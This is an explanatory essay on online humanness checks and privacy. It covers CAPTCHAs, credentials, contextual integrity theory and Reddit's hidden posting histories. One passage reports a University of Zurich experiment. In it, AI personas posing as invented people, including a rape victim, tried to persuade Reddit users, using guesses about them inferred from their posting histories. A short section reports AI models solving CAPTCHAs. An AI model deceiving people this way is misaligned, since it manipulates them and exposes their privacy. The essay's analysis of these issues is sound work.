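# Privacy and proof of humanness on online platforms

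## What platforms need to know about an account, and what each check reveals

Opening an account on a social network, forum, marketplace or review site usually takes an email address and a few minutes. The holder can often choose a pseudonym, a lasting name that is not their legal name and that can gather its own reputation. Readers of a home-repair forum may trust a username's advice on boilers for ten years without learning who wrote it. Impostors have always been able to open accounts this way too. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues point out in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that the cost of human labour limited the damage for a long time, because somebody had to write the false posts.

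AI agents remove much of that cost. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can register, browse, post and reply by itself, either on its own behalf or for a user. Platforms have responded with humanness checks, which test whether a person is behind an account or request. These checks need not show who the person is, but most reveal something, such as a posting history, device details, a face, an iris or a legal name. Some of that information could unmask a person who had good reason to use a pseudonym. Proposals for resolving this conflict between verification and privacy include keeping everyone's posts open to inspection, legal identification, anonymous certificates of personhood, and limits on how fast any visitor may act.

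### Four questions

"Is this account human?" runs together four questions, and a platform can settle one of them while knowing nothing about the rest.

- Is a person present now, at the keyboard or the phone, as the request goes out?
- Does a person direct the account and decide what it does?
- Is it that person's only account on the service?
- Who is the person?

The person who directs an account need not be present when it acts. Someone who sets an agent to buy concert tickets at three in the morning directs the account while asleep. Conversely, some bot operators pay workers to solve a site's "prove you are human" tests. The worker is present for the test but has no say in what the account does next.

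Uniqueness means that one person holds only one account, or a fixed small number, on a service. It matters for polls, upvotes, product ratings and free trials, where platforms need to limit how often each person takes part. A Sybil attack violates uniqueness by having one actor run many accounts that look like separate people, which someone with forty email addresses can do without AI. A platform can check uniqueness without learning identity, just as election officials can tell from ink on a voter's finger that the person has already voted without learning a name from the ink. An identity check guarantees uniqueness only if someone keeps a record, because otherwise the platform will accept the same passport for another account.

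Services differ in which of these they need. A bank has to know who its customer is. A support group for bereaved parents cares mostly that a person directs each account, and may well want to let members open a second one under another name. A news site trying to stop scrapers may need none of the four. *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site only has to know that a visitor is staying within a reasonable rate.

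### Three ways AI enters an account

An agent may post without anyone choosing what it says, even though an operator started it. Limiting such agents to one account each would achieve little. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that anyone holding a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) can copy them and run many instances at once, so nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying each instance to a piece of hardware. An agent also has no legal standing, and any authority it has comes from a person or an organisation. A platform therefore has to apply its account limits and penalties to the operator.

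An agent may also act for a user who is in charge but not present. To the site, it often looks exactly like the user. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations gave their agents their own identities. The rest ran them on shared access keys or on credentials made for people. Sites might willingly admit an agent booking one table for one diner, but Mozilla's *PACT*, a 2026 proposal for anonymous rate limits, reports that they cannot tell it from mass abuse and so block both. Adler and colleagues also worry about the "misleading agent", which misrepresents whose goals it serves.

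A person who posts AI-written text will pass every humanness check, because a person does control the account. It may even be their only account, under their legal name. Someone can scan an iris and paste in a chatbot's essay a minute later. Stricter account checks don't prevent this, so a platform that objects to the essay needs a rule about text and a way to enforce it.

### False accounts and exposed people

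False accounts do real harm. Adler and colleagues describe sockpuppets, which are accounts that pose as separate people to make a claim seem more widely supported, and networks of bots that evade suspension by opening new accounts. Mozilla adds comment spam and credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen passwords on one site after another. Nobody can estimate the total cost with much confidence, but Adler and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that online spam alone cost American firms and consumers 20 billion dollars.

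Humanness checks would catch only some of the abuse on platforms. Any good test of whether a person is present would stop a script that posts spam. An office of paid propagandists would pass, because each writer is a real person, even if they hide who directs them. A uniqueness check would limit each writer to one account, which would make the campaign smaller but not end it. Adler and colleagues fear that institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception may go much further and tie people's legal identities to a complete record of what they do online.

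A check could also expose the person behind an account. Deanonymization means working out who is behind a pseudonym, or that two pseudonyms belong to one person. It can lead to doxxing, the publication of someone's name, address or workplace against their will, and from there to stalking or to retaliation by an employer, a former partner or a state. Adler and colleagues want stronger checks, but they also say anonymity benefits people under oppressive regimes by letting them speak without fear of retribution.

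Platform employees can expose the person behind an account, as can strangers who piece clues together. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors showed that he had looked up the email address and phone number behind an account critical of the Saudi royal family. Many humanness checks now collect far more than these ordinary sign-up details. A leaked address is also harder to remedy than a false account, because the platform can delete the account but the person cannot make the address private again.

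### Why the older checks have weakened

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as distorted letters or a grid of street photographs, designed to be easy for people but too hard for programs. Programs now mostly succeed at them. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used an image-recognition model to solve Google's reCAPTCHA image challenges with 100 percent accuracy, according to the United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*.

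Newer puzzles that require dragging, ordering or restoring a scrambled picture stayed difficult for general-purpose agents for longer. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, a 2025 benchmark of 225 puzzles by Luo, Li and colleagues, people scored 93.3 percent and the best agent 40.0 percent. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle on clean web pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70, while the weakest model averaged 9.4. The two benchmarks use different puzzles, so their scores are not directly comparable.

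Models scored lower in *HLL* when decoys cluttered the page around the puzzle, and lower still when an answer counted only if it included a plausible record of clicks and drags. Real sites do both, so Mozilla's claim that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people goes somewhat beyond this evidence. But developers have released stronger models since, and an attacker does not need a high score. The best model's lowest score was 55.5 percent, on a puzzle that involves clicking icons in order. At that rate, at least one of three independent tries would succeed about 91 percent of the time.

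hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they still work because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. That is probably right for bulk abuse. If a puzzle costs a bot one cent of computing, a million accounts cost $10,000. But thirty accounts, which could swing a discussion in a small forum, cost only thirty cents. Adding to an attacker's costs also doesn't show that a person was there.

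Sites also score visitors without asking them to do anything. They look at the IP address (the number that locates a connection on the network), how the visitor moves through a page, and the browser fingerprint, the combination of settings and features that can single out one browser among many. Advertisers track people with the same signals, so browsers that protect privacy have been removing them. According to Mozilla, people who protect their privacy therefore face more CAPTCHAs, login demands and outright blocks. Many sites then ask for an email address or a login from another service, which brings back the tracking that the browser had prevented.

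All these systems produce both false positives, in which they take a person for a bot, and false negatives, in which they take a bot for a person. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misfired on real traffic and produced "soft blocks" at rates of 7 to 15 percent. Agents that imitate human browsing, meanwhile, routinely get past detection.

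A bot detector with a low error rate can still flag more people than bots, because most accounts belong to people. Suppose a forum has 100,000 accounts, 2,000 of them bots, and its detector catches 95 percent of the bots and wrongly flags 2 percent of the people. It will flag 1,900 bots and 1,960 people. If the forum then demands a passport from every flagged account, it collects more passports from real people than it removes bots.

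Automated traffic has since grown. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. In *The Internet has a second audience*, published on 30 September 2026, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the traffic reaching those sites is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

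Whether bots make up more than half of web traffic depends on what one counts. The dashboard in Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* gives the bots' share of requests for HTML pages, and Osmonbekov reports 57.5 percent for June on Cloudflare's count of webpage requests. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses Cloudflare data for every kind of request and reports 35.49 percent for July to September, up from 30.13 percent a year earlier. The most likely reason for the gap is that a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while a crawler often takes only the text. The French security firm Thales, using a different sample, puts the share at 53 percent and says bots passed half of traffic in 2023. The bots' share is clearly rising, though its exact level is uncertain.

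None of these figures is a share of accounts, though people often quote them that way. Crawlers that gather training data for AI models made up 67.5 percent of AI-driven traffic in a 2026 report by HUMAN Security, a firm that sells bot detection, but crawlers can copy pages without an account. Agents that click links and fill in forms matter more here. HUMAN Security found that their traffic grew 7,851 percent in a year, though growth that fast usually starts from a tiny base. Nobody outside a forum can tell from its traffic how many of its accounts belong to machines.

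### What each check shows, and to whom

The table compares the older checks with their proposed replacements. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer uses after its owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Device attestation is a manufacturer's proof that a device is genuine and runs approved software. An anonymous credential is a digital token that proves something about its holder without naming them. The table covers the kind where an organization, called the issuer, checks people and gives each person only one token.

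| Check | Question it helps to settle | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Presence, at one moment and now weakly | The site learns whether the visitor passed; the puzzle's supplier can also see the IP address and browser |
| Behavioural signals | Presence, as a probability | The site and its anti-abuse contractor learn the IP address, browser fingerprint and movements on the page |
| Posting history | Direction, as far as readers can judge it | Anyone who opens the profile learns the holder's interests, habits and whatever else the posts let slip |
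| Passkey | Presence of someone who can unlock the device | The site learns a key made for that site alone; the fingerprint or face stays on the device |
| Device attestation | None directly; it makes bulk accounts cost hardware | The site learns that the device meets its maker's conditions, and in some designs what software it runs |
| Anonymous credential | Uniqueness, among one issuer's credentials | The issuer learns whatever it examined; the site learns only that the holder has a valid credential |
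| Iris scan | Uniqueness, among everyone enrolled | The scanner's operator captures the iris; the site may receive only a credential |
| Identity document | Identity; uniqueness too, if someone keeps a record | The platform or its contractor learns the legal name, date of birth, photograph and document number |

Only one check in the table addresses who is directing the account, and it relies on judgement. The others take place when someone signs up, logs in or collects a credential, and the person who passes can hand the account to an agent straight afterwards. More intrusive checks have the same limitation. An identity document reveals more than any other check in the table, but it is no better than a CAPTCHA as evidence of who will be writing the posts next week.

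The platform also does not have to collect the sensitive information itself. A separate body can examine a person's iris or identity document and issue a credential, so the site can be assured that the user is unique without holding a name or a scan. Users still have to trust that body to delete what it saw, or at least to guard it.

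## Contextual integrity: judging a check by where the information goes

Whether a check wrongs anyone depends on more than who learns what from it. Most travellers will hand a passport to a hotel clerk, but few would hand it to a stranger on a bus. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on that difference. It holds that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. She set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories had not explained satisfactorily. Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, developed the theory into a step-by-step test.

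In the book, the right to privacy is a right to have information about oneself travel as people in a given setting can reasonably expect, rather than a right to control it or keep it secret. A patient can tell a doctor everything without losing privacy, but revealing even one small fact in the wrong setting may reduce it.

### How the test works

Nissenbaum describes every flow of information by five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The type is the kind of information. The transmission principle is the condition under which it passes, such as confidentiality, consent, need, sale or compulsion.

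When a patient tells a doctor about a lump, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the type of information is a symptom, and the principle governing the flow is confidentiality. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the recipient has changed and the flow breaks a norm. The type of information also matters. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that a patient properly tells a doctor about a physical condition but has no reason to disclose a salary. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, adds that the roles must be meaningful in the setting, such as patient and physician. An analyst can learn little from "user" and "partner", the usual terms in a website's privacy policy.

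The analyst then compares the flow with the setting's existing norms. In Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's online glossary, also titled *Privacy in Context*, a flow can conform to the norms, breach them, or fall into a lacuna, where no norm covers it. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analyst asks who gains and loses, including in power; how the practice affects values such as autonomy and fairness; and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

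A breach therefore creates only a presumption against a practice. Doctors who report certain diseases to public health officials depart from strict confidentiality, and Nissenbaum accepts this because the reporting supports the values of health care itself.

### Three flows worked through

The table applies the parameters to three ways of finding out about an account. An iris code is a string of numbers that a computer derives from a photograph of an eye to check whether it has processed the same eye before.

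| | A stranger opens an author's whole posting history | An iris code goes to a uniqueness database | An identity document goes to a vendor so that someone can post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The author, and anyone the posts mention | The person scanned | The would-be poster |
| Sender | The platform, which gathers posts the author made separately | The scanner's operator | The poster, through the sign-up page |
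| Recipient | Anyone with a browser | The body that runs the database | A company the poster did not choose |
| Type of information | Years of remarks, and what they imply together | A measurement of the body that its owner cannot change | Name, birth date, photograph, document number |
| Transmission principle | No request and no notice; the reader stays unseen | Exchange: the scan earns a credential | Compulsion: without the document, no posting |
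| Result | No settled norm; a breach if the reader misuses it | No settled norm | Breach |

Someone who answers a question about boilers on a forum expects the people in that thread to read the answer. On many forums, regulars also look through a newcomer's earlier posts before they trust the advice, and a newcomer who knows this custom has little ground for complaint. But Nissenbaum insists in the book that "public" does not mean "up for grabs". A reader who finds the same person's posts in a bereavement group and sends them to an employer breaks a norm, even though both pages were open to everyone.

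Many cases fall between these two. For example, someone may read ten years of posts, or have a model summarise them, to decide whether the author is a bot. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (*Countering Privacy Nihilism*, 2025) reject the claim that AI can infer everything from everything, because developers often force a complex trait to fit data that barely bear on it. They still conclude that inference undermines any rule that protects only listed categories of sensitive data. No list would include a remark about a boiler, but a few hundred remarks of that kind might reveal the street where someone lives. Users have not agreed on a norm for this kind of reading, and Reddit's option to hide a posting history has led to arguments about it.

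The iris code has no close precedent. A border officer may scan a traveller's eye, but the state already knows who the traveller is. An optician photographs eyes under a duty of confidentiality. Neither case is much like giving up a body measurement to join a discussion, so the analyst has to evaluate the check without an established norm to compare it with. Iris codes do benefit polls and product ratings. But the database must keep something derived from the eye to recognise a second enrolment, and nobody can replace an eye after a leak. Whoever runs the database can also shut a person out of every site that relies on it.

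Whether a scan is appropriate depends partly on the service's purpose. The same scan could be appropriate for a site that runs polls but not for a support group that lets members hold second accounts. Data-protection regulators in several countries have already acted against one operator, World.

Requiring an identity document to post on a forum breaks existing norms, both for forums and for showing documents. On most forums, posters choose a name and nobody asks for their real one. People do show documents to shops and car-hire firms, and *Online Age Gating* (Apthorpe, Frischmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) treats that practice as a fair baseline for judging online age checks. But a shop assistant looks at the card and hands it back. The paper reports that many commercial age-check services are repurposed identity-verification services that learn and keep more than an age check needs.

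Ticking a consent box does not repair the breach of norms. Nissenbaum argues in a 2011 article on privacy online that norms specific to each setting should limit what websites collect and with whom they share it, whatever the terms of service allow. A poster who must either upload a passport or lose an account is acting under compulsion. The breach could still be justified on a marketplace where strangers take deposits from one another, for example, but it would be much harder to justify on a home-repair forum.

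### When a check reveals almost nothing

One way to improve on the identity document is to send less information. *When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) asks whether that is enough. One of its examples of a privacy-enhancing technology (PET) is an anonymous credential that lets users prove to a pornographic site that they are adults without giving a birth date. The credential is also unlinkable, meaning nobody can tie two uses of it to each other or to the moment it was issued.

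Balsa and Shvartzshnaider consider that flow appropriate, but they worry about the market for age checks. Companies that verify ages profit from selling more verification, and sites with no reason to ask users' ages begin to ask. Those sites can defend the check as anonymous while also requesting a name and address on the same form and demanding a credential that proves the answers true. Users can then no longer keep several personas or give a false birthday to a site that has no business knowing the real one.

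The five parameters show where the harm lies. "Over eighteen" is the same small piece of information whether it goes to a pornographic site or a recipe site. Only the recipient differs, and the recipe site has no need for the information.

Another of their examples, client-side scanning, bears on checks of every kind. This is software that looks for illegal content on a phone before a message leaves it and reports only what it finds. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider point out that when the police receive no report, they learn that the scan of that phone found nothing. Credentials could have a similar side effect. Once most visitors to a site present one, the site can infer something about a visitor who doesn't.

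All this is a forecast, and Balsa and Shvartzshnaider give no case of an anonymous credential spreading in this way. Age checks in general have spread, but legislators drove that expansion rather than companies selling verification. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 American states with laws like the one Texas passed for pornographic sites, and New York's 2024 law on addictive feeds extends age rules to social media.

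Three years later, writing with Apthorpe and Frischmann, Shvartzshnaider is more favourable towards the same technology. They blame outside incentives, such as advertising, and weak privacy law for the expansion of age checks into identity checks. They complain that slippery-slope arguments often prevent evaluation. An age check needs only a yes or no, and they think users would have much more privacy if trusted anonymous credentials replaced every existing age gate.

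The two works disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the credential with different alternatives. The 2023 paper compares it with a site that asks for nothing, while *Online Age Gating* compares it with uploaded documents and self-declared birthdays. A credential improves privacy on a site that would otherwise demand a passport and reduces it on a site that would otherwise ask for nothing. The case for or against credentials depends heavily on which kind of site would adopt them more often, which neither work measures.

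### From age to humanness

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, an anonymous credential that an issuer gives only once to each person. It works much like the age credential, except that a site that limits accounts can also have holders prove they have not reached its limit.

The worry about spread is stronger for this credential than for age checks. Most sites carry nothing that anyone wants to keep from children, which puts some limit on age checks, but almost every site receives bots and so could offer a reason to check for humanness. Adler and colleagues also suggest that holders could combine the token with other credentials, such as proof of where they live or studied. A neighbourhood forum might have a good use for that, but combining credentials is also how a minimal check becomes a full profile in the route Balsa and Shvartzshnaider describe.

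Personhood credentials also put personas at greater risk than age credentials do. An age credential by itself does not affect how many names a person uses, but a personhood credential exists partly so that sites can limit the number. A site could allow five accounts instead of one, so whether a member of the bereavement group could keep a second name would depend on the site's limit.

Other parts of the argument apply poorly to humanness checks. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider attribute the harm to checks that weren't needed, but humanness checks have become more necessary as programs have learned to solve CAPTCHAs. A credential that replaced IP addresses and browser fingerprints as evidence would reduce what a site learns only if the site stopped collecting them.

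An age check is also meant to exclude some people, whereas a humanness check does so only as a side effect, when someone cannot get a credential. Humanness is less sensitive information than age. People who meet in person know that the others are human, and until recently readers could assume that a fluent post was written by a person. A site that learns a user is human mostly recovers something that used to be obvious, which is probably the best reason to treat humanness more leniently than age. However, the issuer may have examined an iris or a passport before giving out the credential, and that flow of information needs its own assessment.

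Neither kind of credential settles whether the user or the software is the sender when an AI agent presents its user's token while the user sleeps. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a June panel with Nissenbaum and Apthorpe, where participants said that agents complicate the usual ideas of sender, recipient and permission. They also warned that the word "agent" can hide whose interests the software serves.

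### Objections from existing norms

A method that compares new practices with old ones tends to favour the old ones. Nissenbaum calls the basic comparison "inherently conservative" in her 2010 book, and Balsa and Shvartzshnaider acknowledge the same tendency in their own analysis. The reply is that defenders of a new practice can overcome this presumption by showing that it serves the setting's values better than the old one did.

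For online accounts, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the check. That seems fair while most people still post without one. But the custom of posting without a check developed when every post took someone some work. The argument that easily produced AI text has made this custom obsolete belongs in the evaluation.

The presumption in favor of custom can also come to favor document checks. If sites demand documents for ten years, that demand becomes the custom from which the next analyst starts. Compulsion makes the change hard to see. At the 2026 symposium, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty presented interviews with nineteen American high-school students, most of whom were comfortable with schools' software collecting their academic data. The students had to use the software, so their comfort may have been closer to compliance. Similarly, a survey might not distinguish people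 who upload a passport to avoid losing ten years of conversations from people who don't mind uploading one.

At the same meeting, Apthorpe described a deliberate version, "context gaming", in which a company uses design tricks to make a questionable flow look normal. He proposes pairing contextual integrity with data minimisation, the European legal principle that organisations should collect only what a stated purpose requires. One of his cases was the age checks on the chat platform Discord. A company that has trained its users to expect excessive data collection may pass a test based on norms but fail one based on necessity, while a company that defines its purpose broadly may pass the necessity test but fail the one based on norms. The pairing seems sensible for humanness checks because "keeping out bots" is a purpose broad enough to justify collecting nearly anything.

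Analysts also have trouble establishing what the norm is. Many use vignette surveys, which vary the parameters of short invented scenarios and ask people how acceptable each flow is, often on a five-point scale. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of air-passenger screening, warns that such scales are too coarse to distinguish one number of false alarms from the next, and that the trade-off is hard to convey in ordinary vignettes. Surveys about bots would have the same problem. Respondents might approve of asking suspected bots for a passport without realising that most of the suspects could be people, as they were in the forum example above. Laws are also an imperfect guide. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that they do not always match the norms people live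 by.

Groups within a setting may disagree, too, and the stronger group's norm may prevail. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises several proposals to address this. Gianclaudio Malgieri wants the theory to include explicit measures of vulnerability. Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin propose a minimum standard of human dignity that every information flow must meet, whatever the local norm. That standard would matter to a dissident on a forum where most members are happy to use their legal names.

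### Diamantis on contextual integrity in court

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues against courts adopting the theory because he predicts it would favour data-hungry companies. When a technology is new, a judge would first have to pick an older setting that resembles it, as scholars once compared search engines with public libraries. If the flow of information departs from the older setting's norms, the judge would then ask whether it still serves the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. Because both steps leave much room for argument, Diamantis expects even a neutral and conscientious judge to be swayed by the better-funded side, which is usually a company with long experience in court. He predicts that privacy protection would shrink over many rulings.

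In a court case over identity documents, a verification company might compare uploading a passport to showing an ID card at a bar. The poster's lawyer might compare it to a landlord demanding a passport from everyone who wants to join a conversation in the pub. The judge's choice of comparison would largely decide the case.

American courts have already reasoned in a similar way about age. Apthorpe and colleagues recount that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Texas age-check law in 2024 after finding that online checks placed no "categorically different" burden on adults than checks in person. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025. The judges were not applying contextual integrity, but the case supports Diamantis on the power of the analogy. It does not show that companies benefit from the analogy, since the party that lost was a trade association for the adult industry.

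The rest of the charge is a prediction about what courts would do with a standard they have not adopted. Diamantis does not offer a better theory and acknowledges that every rival may be worse. The complaint that scholars have been uncritical has firmer support. Of the 151 legal publications since 2019 that Diamantis found mentioning contextual integrity, only ten discussed it critically and chose another framework.

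Nissenbaum's 2010 book offers part of an answer by favouring privacy laws written sector by sector, with each sector's norms set down in the statute. Legislators would then choose the comparison once, in public, and judges would apply the rule. Companies could still lobby legislators over that choice. But if a statute required verification companies to delete every identity document as soon as they had checked it, a well-paid lawyer would have much less room to argue about what a passport upload resembles.

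## Open or hidden posting histories: the dispute on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of communities, called subreddits, on subjects from plumbing to bereavement. Users write under pseudonyms and vote each other's posts up or down, and volunteer moderators enforce each community's rules. Until June 2025, anyone who opened a user's profile page could see everything that user had written in public, as Brinkmann (2025) explained in *Reddit is rolling out options to hide posts and comments*.

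Readers used posting histories as an informal check that a user was human. Someone who doubted a glowing review could look at what else the reviewer had posted. But public histories also put off people who wanted advice about an illness or a marriage, and many of them opened a second account to ask. Reddit gave them an alternative in the first week of June 2025, when it began letting users hide their histories.

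### What the setting hides, and from whom

Reddit profiles still show a user's whole posting history by default, but users can hide all of it or choose which communities appear. According to Neowin, the choice applies to whole communities, so a user can't hide a single comment while showing their other posts in the same community.

Hidden posts disappear only from the user's profile page. They stay in the communities where the user wrote them, with the username attached, so heise online's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile* warned that the setting does not guarantee anonymity. For example, a colleague who reads the same support group as the user will still see the username there.

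Moderators can temporarily see posting histories that users hide from others. Stuff (2025) quotes Reddit's rule that a moderator team can see a user's full history for 28 days after that user posts, comments, messages the team, or asks to join a private community or become an approved poster there. The user's own settings then apply again. Moderators can therefore keep seeing the full histories of regular contributors.

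| Who is looking | What they see if a user hides everything |
|---|---|
| Anyone who opens the profile | No posts or comments |
| Readers of a community | Whatever the user wrote in that community, under the username |
| Moderators of a community where the user was active in the past 28 days | The full history, across all public communities |
| The same moderators after 28 days without activity | Only what other readers see |
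| Someone whose profile posts the user has replied to | The full history, for a limited time |
| Reddit | Everything |

The last row explains part of the company's interest. heise online suspects that Reddit wanted people to post more, and notes that one profile with all of a person's interests is better for targeted advertising than two. The setting hides a user's history from other users but not from Reddit. It may even make a leak more harmful, since a user who gives up a second account now has the posts about football and the posts about an illness under one name.

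### What moderators lose

Moderators soon complained that bot farms were using the setting. The advertising trade site PPC Land describes a thread in r/ModSupport, where moderators ask Reddit staff and one another for help. PPC Land dates both the thread and the setting to January 2025, but other outlets reported the setting as new in June, so the thread must be later.

Moderators argue that a single comment gives them very little to judge, because a paid advertiser and a happy customer may praise the same mattress in the same words. They instead look for accounts that resume posting after a long silence, post in an odd mixture of communities, or repeat themselves. They may also need to compare accounts, because thirty accounts praising one mattress look suspicious only to someone who can see that they all praised the same kettle a month earlier.

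Moderators in the thread consider 28 days of access to a hidden profile too short because farms spread their work across communities and over longer periods. The moderator who started the thread used to follow a farm's accounts into related communities with looser rules and ask the moderators there to report them. When a profile is hidden, moderators can no longer see which communities to warn. Banning an account makes this worse, because a banned account stops interacting with the community and its moderators lose access to the account's history 28 days later.

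Ordinary users lose more than moderators, since they get no 28-day view. Somebody about to send a deposit to a stranger cannot check whether the stranger has told the same story elsewhere. Outside investigators don't get the view either. In 2019, Reddit banned 61 accounts linked to a Russian operation that had spread leaked papers on trade talks between Britain and the United States. It acted on information from Graphika, a research firm, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

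A Reddit employee replied in the thread that moderators could still report what they saw during the 28 days, and that the company's systems would probably catch offenders anyway. Those systems do not depend on what a profile shows, but the best public figure on how well they find covert campaigns dates from 2018. Novaknown recounts that Reddit banned 944 accounts that year that it had linked to the Internet Research Agency in Russia. By Reddit's count, ordinary moderation had already caught 145, or about half, of the 282 accounts that had any karma, the site's score for well-received posts.

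The moderators' evidence is their experience of the work, but the thread does not show how many hidden profiles belong to bots, or how many farms moderators caught before June 2025 and miss now. People also come to r/ModSupport because they have a problem, so satisfied moderators are probably scarce there.

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich suggests that open histories were a weaker defence than moderators remember. For about four months, ending before the setting existed, the researchers ran AI personas in r/changemyview, where people award a point to any reply that changes their mind. The personas posted 1,783 comments under invented identities, including that of a rape victim. Although everyone's history was open, Novaknown reports that the people they argued with apparently noticed nothing, and that the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. Open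 histories help readers who are already suspicious, but most readers have no reason to suspect a well-written comment.

### Why people hide

In the same r/ModSupport thread, a moderator of queer communities said they kept their profile private for their own safety, because of "large numbers of users trying to dox me". Some of these users also turned up in unrelated communities to cause trouble. A harasser can use an open profile to find out where else the target posts, even if the posts don't reveal a name or town.

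Reddit moderators are frequent targets of harassment. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 threads about hate and harassment in which moderators sought help from one another. Moderators therefore have strong reasons to hide their own posting histories, although they are also the users who most want to read other people's.

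A curious person might give up on a posting history after a hundred comments, but software can now read ten years of comments for each of a thousand people. In the Zurich experiment, a second language model read the posting histories of some of the people the personas were answering and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Replies tailored to these guesses changed minds 18 percent of the time, barely more than the 17 percent for generic replies, while human commenters did so roughly 3 percent of the time. Although the guesses added little persuasive power, a stalker or an employer could use the same method to profile people.

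Supporters of the setting can also argue that it follows the site's norms better than an open page did. In the terms of contextual integrity, it gives the information to people with a role (moderators), for a reason (the user has just taken part in their community) and for a limited time. The moderators of a home-repair forum have some claim to know whether a new adviser has been selling boilers elsewhere, but much less claim to read the adviser's posts about a divorce, which the 28-day view also includes.

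Hiding a posting history does not fully conceal it, however. One moderator in the thread recommended third-party tools that search archived Reddit data, which take some technical skill to use. A determined harasser can learn to use them as easily as a determined moderator can, so the setting stops casual snooping much better than it stops sustained harassment or investigation.

It has also made privacy look suspicious. One person in the thread planned to stop interacting with anyone whose whole profile was hidden, and another had begun to permanently ban users with hidden profiles who broke a rule. Avoiding everyone with a hidden profile would mostly punish people. If 60 percent of the bots and 10 percent of the people hide their histories on the forum imagined earlier, which has 2,000 bots among 100,000 accounts, then 1,200 bots and 9,800 people have hidden profiles, or about eight people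 for every bot. The real proportions are unknown, but people will outnumber bots among hidden profiles unless bots are very common or very few people hide their histories. The harsher bans are easier to defend because they apply only to users who have broken a rule.

### Proposals in between

The moderator who started the thread proposed that Reddit keep the setting but limit it to accounts at least a year old. Farms would then have to leave their activity visible for a year or buy aged accounts, which cost more than registering new ones in bulk.

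Judging by account prices, this would raise the cost without making it prohibitive. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found one seller, AccsMarket, offering new Reddit accounts at 9.3 cents and accounts registered in 2022 at 55.5 cents. A farm buying a thousand accounts would pay $555 instead of $93. The difference would hurt a spammer who loses most accounts within days, but would hardly matter to a company promoting a mattress. Operators could also register accounts now and leave them idle, though moderators look for accounts that start posting after a year of silence.

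The rule would not burden most established users, but it would burden newcomers, including someone who joins to ask for help leaving a violent partner. That person could use a separate account, as people did before 2025, which is inconvenient but workable. The proposal seems reasonable on balance, provided nobody expects it to stop well-funded campaigns.

Other moderators suggested keeping the setting but letting moderators see histories for longer, or relaxing the limits in stages as an account builds up a record. Longer access would address the complaint about slow-moving farms, but it would also expose innocent users for longer to volunteers they may not know or trust. A gay teenager who comments once in a hostile community already lets its moderators see, for four weeks, every other public community he posts in. Extending that period to a year would make a careless comment considerably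 more dangerous.

### The March 2026 policy

While moderators argued about profiles, Reddit was planning checks that would not require anyone to read a profile. After the Zurich experiment became public in April 2025, chief executive Steve Huffman announced that the company would need to know whether a user was human and, in some places, an adult. Social Media Today reported that Reddit would rely on outside services because, Huffman wrote, "we never want to know your name or who you are". In a March 2026 interview, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he called the idea "ass in seat", meaning that a human is using Reddit right now, whatever tools they use.

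Huffman published the policy on 25 March 2026. Part of it continued Reddit's existing removal of about 100,000 bot accounts a day. PPC Land (2026) first presented that figure as an escalation, then corrected its article to explain that Reddit had long been removing accounts on this scale.

On 31 March, Reddit began labelling the profiles of permitted automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. Reddit encouraged people to keep their automation and their personal posts in separate accounts. Otherwise, a moderator who uses a script for routine chores might receive a label even though she types all her comments herself. Huffman acknowledged that such cases were a grey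 area.

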